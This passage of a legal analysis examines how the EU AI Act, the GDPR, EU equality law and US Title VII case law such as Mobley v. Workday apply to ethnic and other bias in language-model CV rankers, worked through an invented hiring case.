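The outcome then depends on the assistant's purpose. Freshfields and the Future of Privacy Forum both report that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans give inferring race from a voice as an example of a forbidden use. An assistant sold to call centres to record callers' ethnic origin would be high-risk on the Commission's reading. An assistant that adapts to a Senegalese accent only to understand the caller has a different purpose, and the exception for ancillary features might also apply.

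It is less clear whether a general voice assistant that guesses a user's origin when asked is a biometric categorisation system. Calling it one would be odd if its provider neither built nor advertised it for that use. But the Commission interprets the intended purpose of general-purpose products broadly, so the provider would be wise to exclude the use explicitly.

Accents can also be evidence of where someone comes from. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page describes a tool that analyses the dialect in a voice sample to help establish an asylum seeker's country and region of origin. This is not biometric identification, because the tool doesn't establish who the person is. The Commission refers readers to its guidance on point 1(b) and migration without saying whether the tool is high-risk. Country of origin is not the same as ethnic origin, though a dialect may suggest both.

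In the invented case, a model that can process images might receive Mr Diallo's face as well as his name, because applicants in Germany often include a photo in their CV. If the software firm added a feature that labelled each applicant's photo by race, the ban would apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban would not cover a system that categorised people by skin or eye colour, even though skin colour can be a close proxy for race. A developer may also label a lawfully acquired dataset by ethnicity to stop a recruitment algorithm from disadvantaging certain groups. This exception would probably not cover sorting current applicants.

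A company that instructs a general image model to sort applicants' photos by race should fall under the ban even if the model's provider does not. The ban covers use as well as sale, and Article 3(40) refers only to a system "for the purpose of" categorising people, without specifying whose purpose, so the company's own purpose should count. Point 1(b), by contrast, depends on the provider's intended purpose.

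The AI Omnibus gives the provider a further argument. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans apply even if the provider never intended such output, as long as the output is reasonably foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that legislators added no such test to the biometric ban. This suggests that the ability to guess race is not enough on its own for a model to be banned, although a court could decide that the new wording has no bearing on the older bans.

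The last case is a model that gives different answers to speakers of different dialects but never mentions anyone's race. Written dialect is not biometric input. Speech may be, but the model's output is advice or a judgement, not an ethnic group. Nobody designed the model to sort speakers, so it also lacks the necessary purpose. The three provisions therefore don't apply, however much the answers differ. The dialect gap in convictions that Hofmann and colleagues found would not by itself make the models they tested biometric categorisation systems.

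A hidden inference is arguably enough for point 1(b) to apply, because the point requires an inference and does not mention a visible label. The Commission's airport example gives this some support, since the system first sorts travellers by ethnic origin and then uses those categories to build profiles such as "solo passenger". A call centre system that deliberately routed callers by inferred ethnic origin should likewise be high-risk, even if no employee saw the categories. But the developer of that system would have intended the categorisation, and a probe that detects ethnicity in an ordinary model's activations does not show that its developer intended the same.

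### Inferred origin as sensitive data

The GDPR forbids processing special categories of data, including data revealing racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. This rule can also cover inferences from names, because the data don't have to come from a face or a voice.

The Court of Justice interpreted these categories broadly in case C-184/20 (2022). A Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and the declarations appeared online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that the case began when the authorities sanctioned someone for failing to file a declaration. A spouse's name is not sensitive in itself, but it can reveal someone's sexual orientation through an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The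 Court held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait also receive special protection. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Publication of public sector workers sensitive date* explains that the Court relied on the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection. Wiggin reports that a narrower interpretation would also have treated some types of sensitive data differently from others.

Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* reads the ruling as covering every special category, including ethnic origin. If the assistant writes "probably West African" beside Mr Diallo's name and the company saves the note, the company is clearly processing data about his ethnic origin, even if the guess is wrong. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepts that inferences about sensitive traits can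 be special category data. The law is less clear when the inference exists only as a pattern in the model's activations and disappears once the ranking is finished.

The case for including such unstated inferences is that the Court looked at what data can reveal. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, C-252/21, it confirmed that processing that can reveal sensitive information counts as processing special categories of personal data, whether or not the information is accurate and whatever the company's aim. Having no purpose to categorise would therefore not help the company, although it takes many systems outside the AI Act's biometric rules. "Comparison or deduction" also fairly describes how a model might get from a name and a school in Dakar to a pattern associated with West African origin. And if only written guesses counted, companies would have a reason to prefer systems whose guesses stay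 hidden.

One counterargument is that an unstated inference reveals nothing to anyone. The Lithuanian declarations were online, where neighbours and employers could make inferences from them, whereas nobody reads a model's activations in ordinary use. Garg's results also show that a successful probe may only be detecting the wording of a text. A rule broad enough to cover any name that could suggest an origin would also be impractical, because every CV and payroll would contain special category data and employers would need an Article 9 exception for even the most routine work.

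A compromise would be to require that the system actually makes the deduction and that its output depends on it. A folder of CVs would then be ordinary personal data, but ranking the CVs by inferred origin would count as processing sensitive data. This seems the most workable solution, though it is narrower than the Court's wording. Under this approach, a company test that varied several cues separately could provide evidence that the assistant processes data about ethnic origin, but a probe result alone could not.

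The EU's data protection authorities do not appear to have said in 2025 or 2026 how C-184/20 applies to inferences that a language model never states. The Commission's guidelines from those years interpret the AI Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum is still calling for guidance on how the Act and the GDPR fit together. The two laws can lead to different results. Someone's explicit consent might make it lawful under the GDPR to infer their race from a photo, but the AI Act's ban has no exception for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the GDPR takes priority because the AI Act "shall not affect" it. A simpler reading is that companies must comply with both, since a GDPR exception lifts only the GDPR's own prohibition.

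C-184/20 offers much less protection against inferences about gender, because sex is not a special category. This is slightly odd, since a reader of the Lithuanian declarations would have had to infer two people's genders to deduce anyone's sexual orientation. The GDPR's ordinary rules still apply to a guess that an applicant is a woman, but if the assistant ranked her lower because of it, she would have to rely mainly on discrimination law.

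## What EU law requires about bias, whether or not a system is high-risk

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will impose duties on both the software firm and the logistics company because the CV ranker is high-risk. Several of these duties deal with bias. Equality law and data protection law already apply to the ranker, and would apply in the same way if the recruiter ranked the CVs with a plain chatbot.

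### Bias in the data

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and testing data for possible biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination (point (f) of paragraph 2). The provider must also take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases (point (g)). The data have to suit the people and places the system is meant for. A firm that sold its ranker to German employers but tested it only with US names would probably not meet this requirement.

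If developing a system involves no model training, these rules cover only the testing data. The software firm trained no model itself but built the ranker on one that another company had trained. The Act is unclear about whether the firm is responsible for that model's training text, which it has never seen and could hardly examine. The firm must at least check the data it uses itself, such as its test CVs.

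The firm can also demand help from the model's developer under Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between them specifying the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Developers who release components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

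The Act never defines bias, as Meding points out, and some mathematical measures of fairness are incompatible with each other. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second meet the requirements. A ranker that shortlisted exactly those 80 people would treat all qualified applicants alike, but the selection rates would be 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6. To equalise the rates at 40%, it would have to drop ten qualified people from the first group and add ten unqualified people from the second. A provider that picks its measure after seeing the results can make almost any ranker look fair, a practice Meding calls "fairness hacking".

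### Waiting for the standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill such gaps. Once the EU recognises a standard as "harmonised", the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the duties it covers. The standard on managing bias is unfinished. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, lists a draft dated November 2026, two years after work began. The draft covers bias from an algorithm's design as well as bias in data, so it goes further than the wording of Article 10.

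The page describes the draft's subject as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That would be a poor test on its own, because discrimination can be unlawful whether or not a company wanted it. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, questions whether it is feasible or legitimate to leave such matters to those bodies. Another standard, on quality management, passed its final vote in June 2026, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page lists it as not yet harmonised.

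Meding concludes that the Act's provisions on high-risk systems will benefit from the forthcoming standards. This understates the difficulty, because for now the software firm knows that it must look for bias, but not which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. The 6-point gap in the paired test might be acceptable under one reasonable standard but not another.

### Feedback loops and human oversight

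A biased system can also create data that make its successor more biased. In an example from the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a hiring assistant disadvantages one group, and its developer then retrains it on the resulting decisions. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible, but according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, this duty covers only systems that "continue to learn" after release. If the software firm instead retrained the ranker once a year and sold it as a new version, the loop would fall under Article 10, which specifically mentions data in which earlier outputs influence later inputs.

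It is less clear whether the duty in Article 15 applies when a model's weights stay fixed but its prompt contains a record of earlier hires. In the hiring game by Wu and colleagues, models began to segregate invented groups under roughly these conditions. Engineers might not call this learning in the sense of Article 15, but the danger is the same, so a provider that gives its assistant a memory of past decisions would be wise to assume the duty applies.

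Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, overrule it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The deployer must then assign people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, but the Act sets no test of whether their oversight works. Wilson and other researchers found that people often follow biased recommendations, so even a trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the ranker may rarely do so.

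Article 26 contains most of the logistics company's other duties. The company must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Before using such a system on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must inform them and their representatives. Member states may give workers stronger protection, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

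The company does not have to run a paired test, because Article 26 ties its monitoring to the provider's instructions. If those instructions mention only crashes and slow responses, the company could follow them for years without noticing that the ranker treats names differently. But once it has reason to think that normal use endangers fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the supervisory authority and stop using the ranker. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident under the Act, so if the ranker has already discriminated against real applicants, the company may have to report that immediately.

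### Impact assessments and explanations

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm those people face, how human oversight will work and what will happen if the harm occurs. They must then send the results to the supervisory authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

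A city council that bought the same ranker to hire an accountant would therefore have to do the assessment, but the logistics company would not, even though applicants face the same risk in both cases. The difference matters less in practice because the company will probably need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR for large-scale profiling of applicants. Under the AI Omnibus, deployers who need both assessments can reuse parts of one in the other.

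Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III for a decision that significantly affects them, and they consider the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Telling an applicant that the assistant compared CVs with the job advertisement and that the recruiter read only the top 40 would explain the system's role, but it might not explain why he ranked 52nd.

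It is unclear when this right starts to apply. The AI Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right only covers high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. A court could use the definition early and enforce the right now, or conclude that the right doesn't cover any system yet. Austria's social affairs ministry has already commissioned a consumer guide to the right, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025).

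| Duty | Who owes it | In the CV case |
|---|---|---|
| Examine data for bias and correct it (Article 10) | Provider | Software firm |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider | Software firm |
| Limit feedback loops (Article 15) | Provider of a system that keeps learning | Software firm, if the ranker keeps learning |
| Oversee, monitor and inform applicants (Article 26) | Deployer | Logistics company |
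| Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Certain deployers | Nobody |
| Explain a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | Logistics company |

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Checking whether real applicants of different ethnic origins fare equally requires data on their origins, which the GDPR generally forbids processing. The original AI Act contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In the AI Omnibus, lawmakers moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They reasoned that deployers can also cause bias. The exception is already in force, so providers can use it to prepare for 2027.

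The processing has to be strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, and the following safeguards apply to everyone:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
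- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

A paired test with invented names on anonymised CVs needs no sensitive data about real people, so the logistics company would have no reason to use Article 4a for it. Comparing the selection rates of real applicants does need such data, because synthetic data cannot show how they fared. The company could ask applicants to state their ethnic origin voluntarily and keep the answers from the recruiter. Guessing origin from names would be less accurate, as the results of Pipal and colleagues show, so it would be harder to defend as necessary.

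The ban on sharing causes a practical problem because the logistics company has the applicants, but the software firm has the system and the expertise to correct it. A strict reading of the ban would stop the company from sending the firm a list of applicants with their ethnic origins. It could also stop the company from using an outside chatbot to guess those origins. The company could instead calculate the selection rates itself and send the firm only the totals, provided the groups are large enough that no one can identify individuals.

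Checks for bias by sex or age do not require Article 4a, because sex and age are not special categories of data. Data about disability usually do fall into a special category, because they are health data, and many applicants have good reason to fear revealing them to an employer. Disabled people also differ so much from one another that a single selection rate may hide the disadvantage of, say, blind applicants, so a company could collect very sensitive information and learn little from it. Testing invented CVs that mention different disabilities would often be a better start.

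The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also worried about going too far. In a joint opinion of January 2026, they accepted a wider exception in principle, but asked lawmakers to keep the strict necessity requirement and to limit the exception to sufficiently serious cases. The final text requires strict necessity for all systems. For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This condition limits the exception, but a company could argue that almost any bias between ethnic groups meets it.

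Article 4a permits providers of systems that are not high-risk to check for bias but does not require them to, so a chatbot company that never checks its salary advice for discrimination does not breach that article.

### The developers of general-purpose models

Article 53 places separate duties on the developer of the general-purpose model beneath the ranker. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including, where applicable, its methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data. It must also give information to firms that build on the model, but the Act's list of what those firms must receive does not mention bias. The software firm may therefore have to negotiate for information about bias in its agreement under Article 25(4).

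Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission, developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and only its safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk.

Experts drafted this chapter amid controversy over whether it would cover discrimination. In March 2025, the campaign group Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the third draft put discrimination on a list of optional risks, although recital 110 of the Act names it as an example of a systemic risk. The group blamed a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it (CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*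 (2025)).

The final version is a compromise. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them, but developers must draw on a list of further examples, including risks to non-discrimination, when they identify other systemic risks from their model. The chapter also mentions "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of such risks. Developers therefore have to consider discrimination, but they have to analyse it in depth only if they conclude that it is a systemic risk of their model.

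A developer could fairly easily argue that discrimination in hiring is not a systemic risk, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models discriminate too. But some biases may be stronger in more capable models, as Wu and colleagues found, and one model's bias can spread through all the products built on it, which is another of the chapter's criteria. The case for treating discrimination in hiring as a systemic risk is reasonable, but the Code leaves the first judgement to the developer, which would have to pay for the analysis.

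### Equality law

The main EU equality directives cover different areas of life. The Race Equality Directive applies to work, education, social protection, housing and other goods and services. Separate directives forbid sex discrimination at work and in most goods and services. The Employment Equality Directive covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. If a shop's chatbot gave older customers worse offers, EU equality directives would not forbid it, although national law might.

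The directives prohibit discrimination on all these grounds in recruitment. They contain no exception for employers who rely on bought software, so the logistics company cannot defend a discriminatory shortlist by blaming its supplier. It may be able to recover its losses from the software firm in a separate claim under their contract.

To justify indirect discrimination, the company has to show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Suppose the ranker marks down foreign degrees because some don't cover German tax law. Hiring an accountant who knows German tax law is a legitimate aim, but a short test of that knowledge would serve it better and disadvantage fewer people, so it's hard to argue that the penalty is necessary. For direct discrimination by ethnic origin, the main exception is a genuine occupational requirement, which an accounting job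 would hardly ever have.

The Court of Justice has already considered discrimination through a cue for ethnicity. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, while meters elsewhere were at about eye level. The company used no list of Roma customers, but the Court held that this could still be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons related to ethnic origin. The Court also allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to bring a claim, because she suffered the same disadvantage.

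A later case, *Jyske Finans* (2017), supports the opposite conclusion. A Danish lender had demanded extra identification from a customer because his driving licence gave a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court decided that country of birth alone does not determine a person's ethnic origin, which depends on several factors. An employer might argue by analogy that penalising one name or one foreign school does not penalise an ethnic group. That argument would be much weaker if the company's test showed that West African names, schools and associations all lowered an applicant's rank.

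### Proving what happened inside the system

Applicants rarely know how an employer compared them with others, so the directives divide the burden of proof. The applicant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. A suspicion is not enough, but the applicant does not have to explain how the software works. The employer then has to prove that it did not discriminate.

Opaque systems can make this first step easier. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees of a Danish company could not tell how it calculated their pay supplements. The Court held that if women in a relatively large group earned less on average than men, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. A language model closely resembles that system, since even the company using it may be unable to say why it ranked one CV above another. The model's opacity would then count against the employer.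 But *Danfoss* required figures about many employees, and a rejected applicant normally has only their own result.

*Meister* (2012) concerned a Russian-born engineer who had applied twice to a German software company, which rejected her without an interview and refused to say whom it had hired. The Court held that EU equality law gave her no right to this information, but that a court may consider an employer's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

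A Dutch case about exam software shows how evidence can change the outcome. A Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam complained that the software had trouble detecting her face. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, found enough evidence to presume indirect racial discrimination and asked the university to disprove it. The university then produced data from her exams, and in 2023 the Institute concluded that the software had not disadvantaged her, though it criticised how the university had handled her complaint. The Institute examined the software's effects even though the software had no field for race.

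### The Facebook job advertisements

The clearest European decisions on systems that sort people without explicit instructions to do so concern Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements there without targeting either gender. Facebook's algorithm showed mechanics' jobs mainly to men and jobs such as preschool teaching mainly to women.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex in the Netherlands. The outcome was skewed and Meta had not justified it, even though the advertiser had not asked for men or women and the algorithm's stated goal of finding interested users was neutral. The Institute said Meta should have monitored its algorithm for gender stereotypes and corrected it. The Defender of Rights, France's equality body, reached the same conclusion in October 2025 after a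 complaint by Global Witness and two French women's organisations. It asked Meta to report on its remedies within three months.

Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would, and neither concerned a language model. Still, both bodies treated the skewed results as enough to require an explanation, without needing to find a category called "women" inside the algorithm. This approach suits language models because researchers still disagree about what such a category would look like in them. If a recruiter's AI assistant produced equally skewed shortlists, the same reasoning should apply. No European court or equality body appears to have decided a case about discrimination by a language model yet, so it is uncertain how they would treat a gap as small as 6 points or results that change from one run to the next.

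### Automated decisions after SCHUFA

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. Before then, companies could argue that Article 22 did not apply to them because a person made the final choice. The case concerned someone who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank took the decision.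 The Court reasoned that accepting this argument could leave people without legal protection, because the agency would not count as making the decision and the bank could not explain the score.

In the CV case, the recruiter reads the top 40 of 200 applications. The ranking is the only assessment the other 160 applicants receive, so Article 22 very probably applies to their rejections. It is less clear whether it applies to the top 40. If the recruiter reads their CVs properly and often departs from the ranking, she makes the decision. If she nearly always interviews the five highest-ranked applicants, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that her involvement may not be enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

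A person affected by such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court held that providing a complex formula is not enough. The company has to explain in plain terms how it used the person's data. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a paired test. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it has to show that information to the authority or court, which then decides what the person may see.

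### Who must do what in the CV case

The software firm should examine the ranker before December 2027. It could test the ranker now with German CVs and several kinds of cue, and tell its customers how the results differed between groups. From December 2027, Article 13 will require the ranker's instructions to include its performance for particular groups, where appropriate. The model's developer should supply documentation and the agreed technical access.

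The logistics company has found a 6-point gap between German and West African names. It should stop relying on the ranker for accounting jobs, tell the software firm and have people read the applications the ranker left out. The AI Act does not yet require the company to suspend the ranker and alert the authority, but equality law already applies to its next shortlist. If the software firm supplies a corrected version, the company can repeat the paired test before using it.

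Suppose a real Mamadou Diallo, whose name someone had put on Lukas Weber's CV, applies for the next vacancy, comes 52nd and is rejected. He can ask the company for a copy of his personal data, which should include his rank and any note about his supposed origin. He can also ask whether the decision was automated and how the ranker used his data, and demand that a person reconsider his application. If Article 86 applies by then, it also gives him a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law does not provide one.

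He has no general right to see the other applicants' CVs, but under *Meister* a complete refusal to answer could help him in court. He could also complain to the data protection authority, the equality body or the AI Act's supervisory authority. The AI Omnibus amendments let bodies that enforce equality law obtain AI Act documentation through the supervisory authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body could then get the figures for many applicants that Mr Diallo lacks.

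If he wants compensation, he should claim it quickly, because Germany's General Equal Treatment Act has traditionally given applicants two months from the rejection. The Act does not entitle him to the job, and it caps compensation for non-financial harm at three months' salary if he would not have been hired even without discrimination.

The company's paired test could become the most important evidence in his case. A 6-point gap across 1,000 CVs could well be enough for a court to presume discrimination, even though it doesn't prove that his own name was the reason he didn't get an interview. The company would then have to show that his application would have failed under any name. It would be in a much better position if it had stopped using the ranker when it found the gap.

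## How regulators and courts outside the EU have treated such bias

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Job applicants there who suspect that hiring software discriminated against them rely mainly on civil rights laws that Congress wrote for human employers, although several states and New York City have added their own rules.

### Treatment and impact under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other US federal laws cover disability, and age for people 40 and over. In a claim of disparate treatment, the applicant must prove that the employer intended to treat people differently because of such a characteristic, but not that it disliked the group. In *Manhart* (1978), the Los Angeles water and power department took larger pension contributions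 from women because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful even though the statistic was accurate, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man.

A claim of disparate impact does not require discriminatory intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an electricity company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company could not show that they predicted job performance. The Supreme Court found a violation of Title VII without proof that the company meant to discriminate.

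Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into Title VII in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This helps applicants who challenge a language model's ranking, because they could hardly say which part of the model lowered their rank.

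A ranker that marks down applicants from certain colleges or postcodes works much like Duke Power's diploma rule. Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that such details allow good guesses about race. But an applicant who claims disparate impact doesn't have to prove that the software guessed anyone's race. Evidence of unequal results and their cause therefore matters more here than the researchers' dispute about what counts as categorisation.

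A ranker that places the same CV lower under a West African name is harder to classify under US law. The name changes the result, which looks like disparate treatment, but the employer may never have intended or noticed it. Lack of intent matters in the US, unlike in the EU, so the applicant would probably do better to claim disparate impact. The remedies for disparate impact include back pay and an order to change the practice, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows punitive damages and compensation for distress only in cases of intentional discrimination.

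### How much the four-fifths benchmark counts

The four-fifths benchmark comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It does not bind courts, which also consider whether chance could explain a gap. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about drug tests on police officers' hair, about 98.7% of Black officers and 99.7% of white officers passed, a ratio of 0.99. A federal appeals court still found a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant over eight years of tests.

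The logistics company's paired test would look bad by either measure, because the ratio is 0.75 and the gap is highly significant. The test would be strong evidence that the ranker caused a difference, but a US court would also want to know how real applicants fared.

A good overall hiring record would not excuse a biased first screening. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees passed a written exam for promotion at 68% of the white rate. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones and argued that the final result was fair. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument because the exam had denied individual Black candidates a chance at promotion.

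Title VII also limits how employers can correct a gap. It forbids them to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, so adding points to CVs with West African names would be very risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The Court left employers free to consider fairness when they design a test, so a company would be safer correcting a ranker before using it than changing the results afterwards.

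### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US case about hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and screen applications. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, which strongly indicates both his race and his age. He also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate tests from pymetrics, the supplier whose records Bommasani and colleagues studied.

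The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because the complaint did not support any of his theories about why a software vendor should be liable, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Mobley added detail and filed again, this time with the support of a US federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let most of the case proceed. Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. She refused to draw "an artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers". Otherwise, employers could hand their hiring decisions to software and leave applicants with little recourse.

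Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that sells a tool it has secretly designed to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know this, so they have no intent to discriminate. If the law did not cover the vendor, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Not every vendor is an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and excludes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has not taken part in the decision. The software firm in the invented case looks much more like Workday, because it sells a tool that assesses applicants. A chatbot company falls in between. Unlike a spreadsheet, its model assesses CVs by criteria that the recruiter never specified. The company may never have agreed to perform a hiring function for anyone, but that defence weakens the more it advertises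 its chatbot to recruiters.

Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to continue because the many employers that rejected Mobley all used Workday. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because a vendor can know that its product has unequal effects without intending them. She also held that Workday was not an "employment agency", because it screens applicants but does not find them.

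In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) expanded the case by allowing the plaintiffs to notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim. The group consists of applicants whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 but not recommended. One of the tools rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Judge Lin left the parties to work out which ratings count as a recommendation. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so hundreds of millions of people might be eligible. Lin replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to keep people from being told about the case.

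Workday also argued that its tools affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin did not see this as an obstacle so early in the case, because statistics could still show a net effect across all the employers. Relying on an overall figure may become a problem for the plaintiffs later, because it can hide gaps in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics records. Lin can still break up the group once both sides have exchanged their evidence.

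The plaintiffs' lawyers announced a deadline of 7 March 2026 for joining the case (Wiggins Childs, *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, 2026). *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the case had thousands of plaintiffs by late April. Workday had argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims, a view that two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have taken. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March, according to HR Dive (2026).

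In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed, including claims by people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and that state law can make it directly liable for its own part in hiring. Lin allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software uses medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

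On 6 July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the parties were still exchanging evidence then. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far mostly concern who can sue, whom they can sue and under which laws.

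Workday denies the allegations. "Our technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits," the company said in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even if this is true, it does not rebut a claim of disparate impact, since qualifications such as a particular degree can be proxies for protected traits. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products, but Law360 reports a ruling of 1 June that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot examine them. Privilege may encourage companies to test candidly, because a bad result won't automatically help their opponents, but it also leaves outsiders with little reason to rely on a vendor's assurance that it tests.

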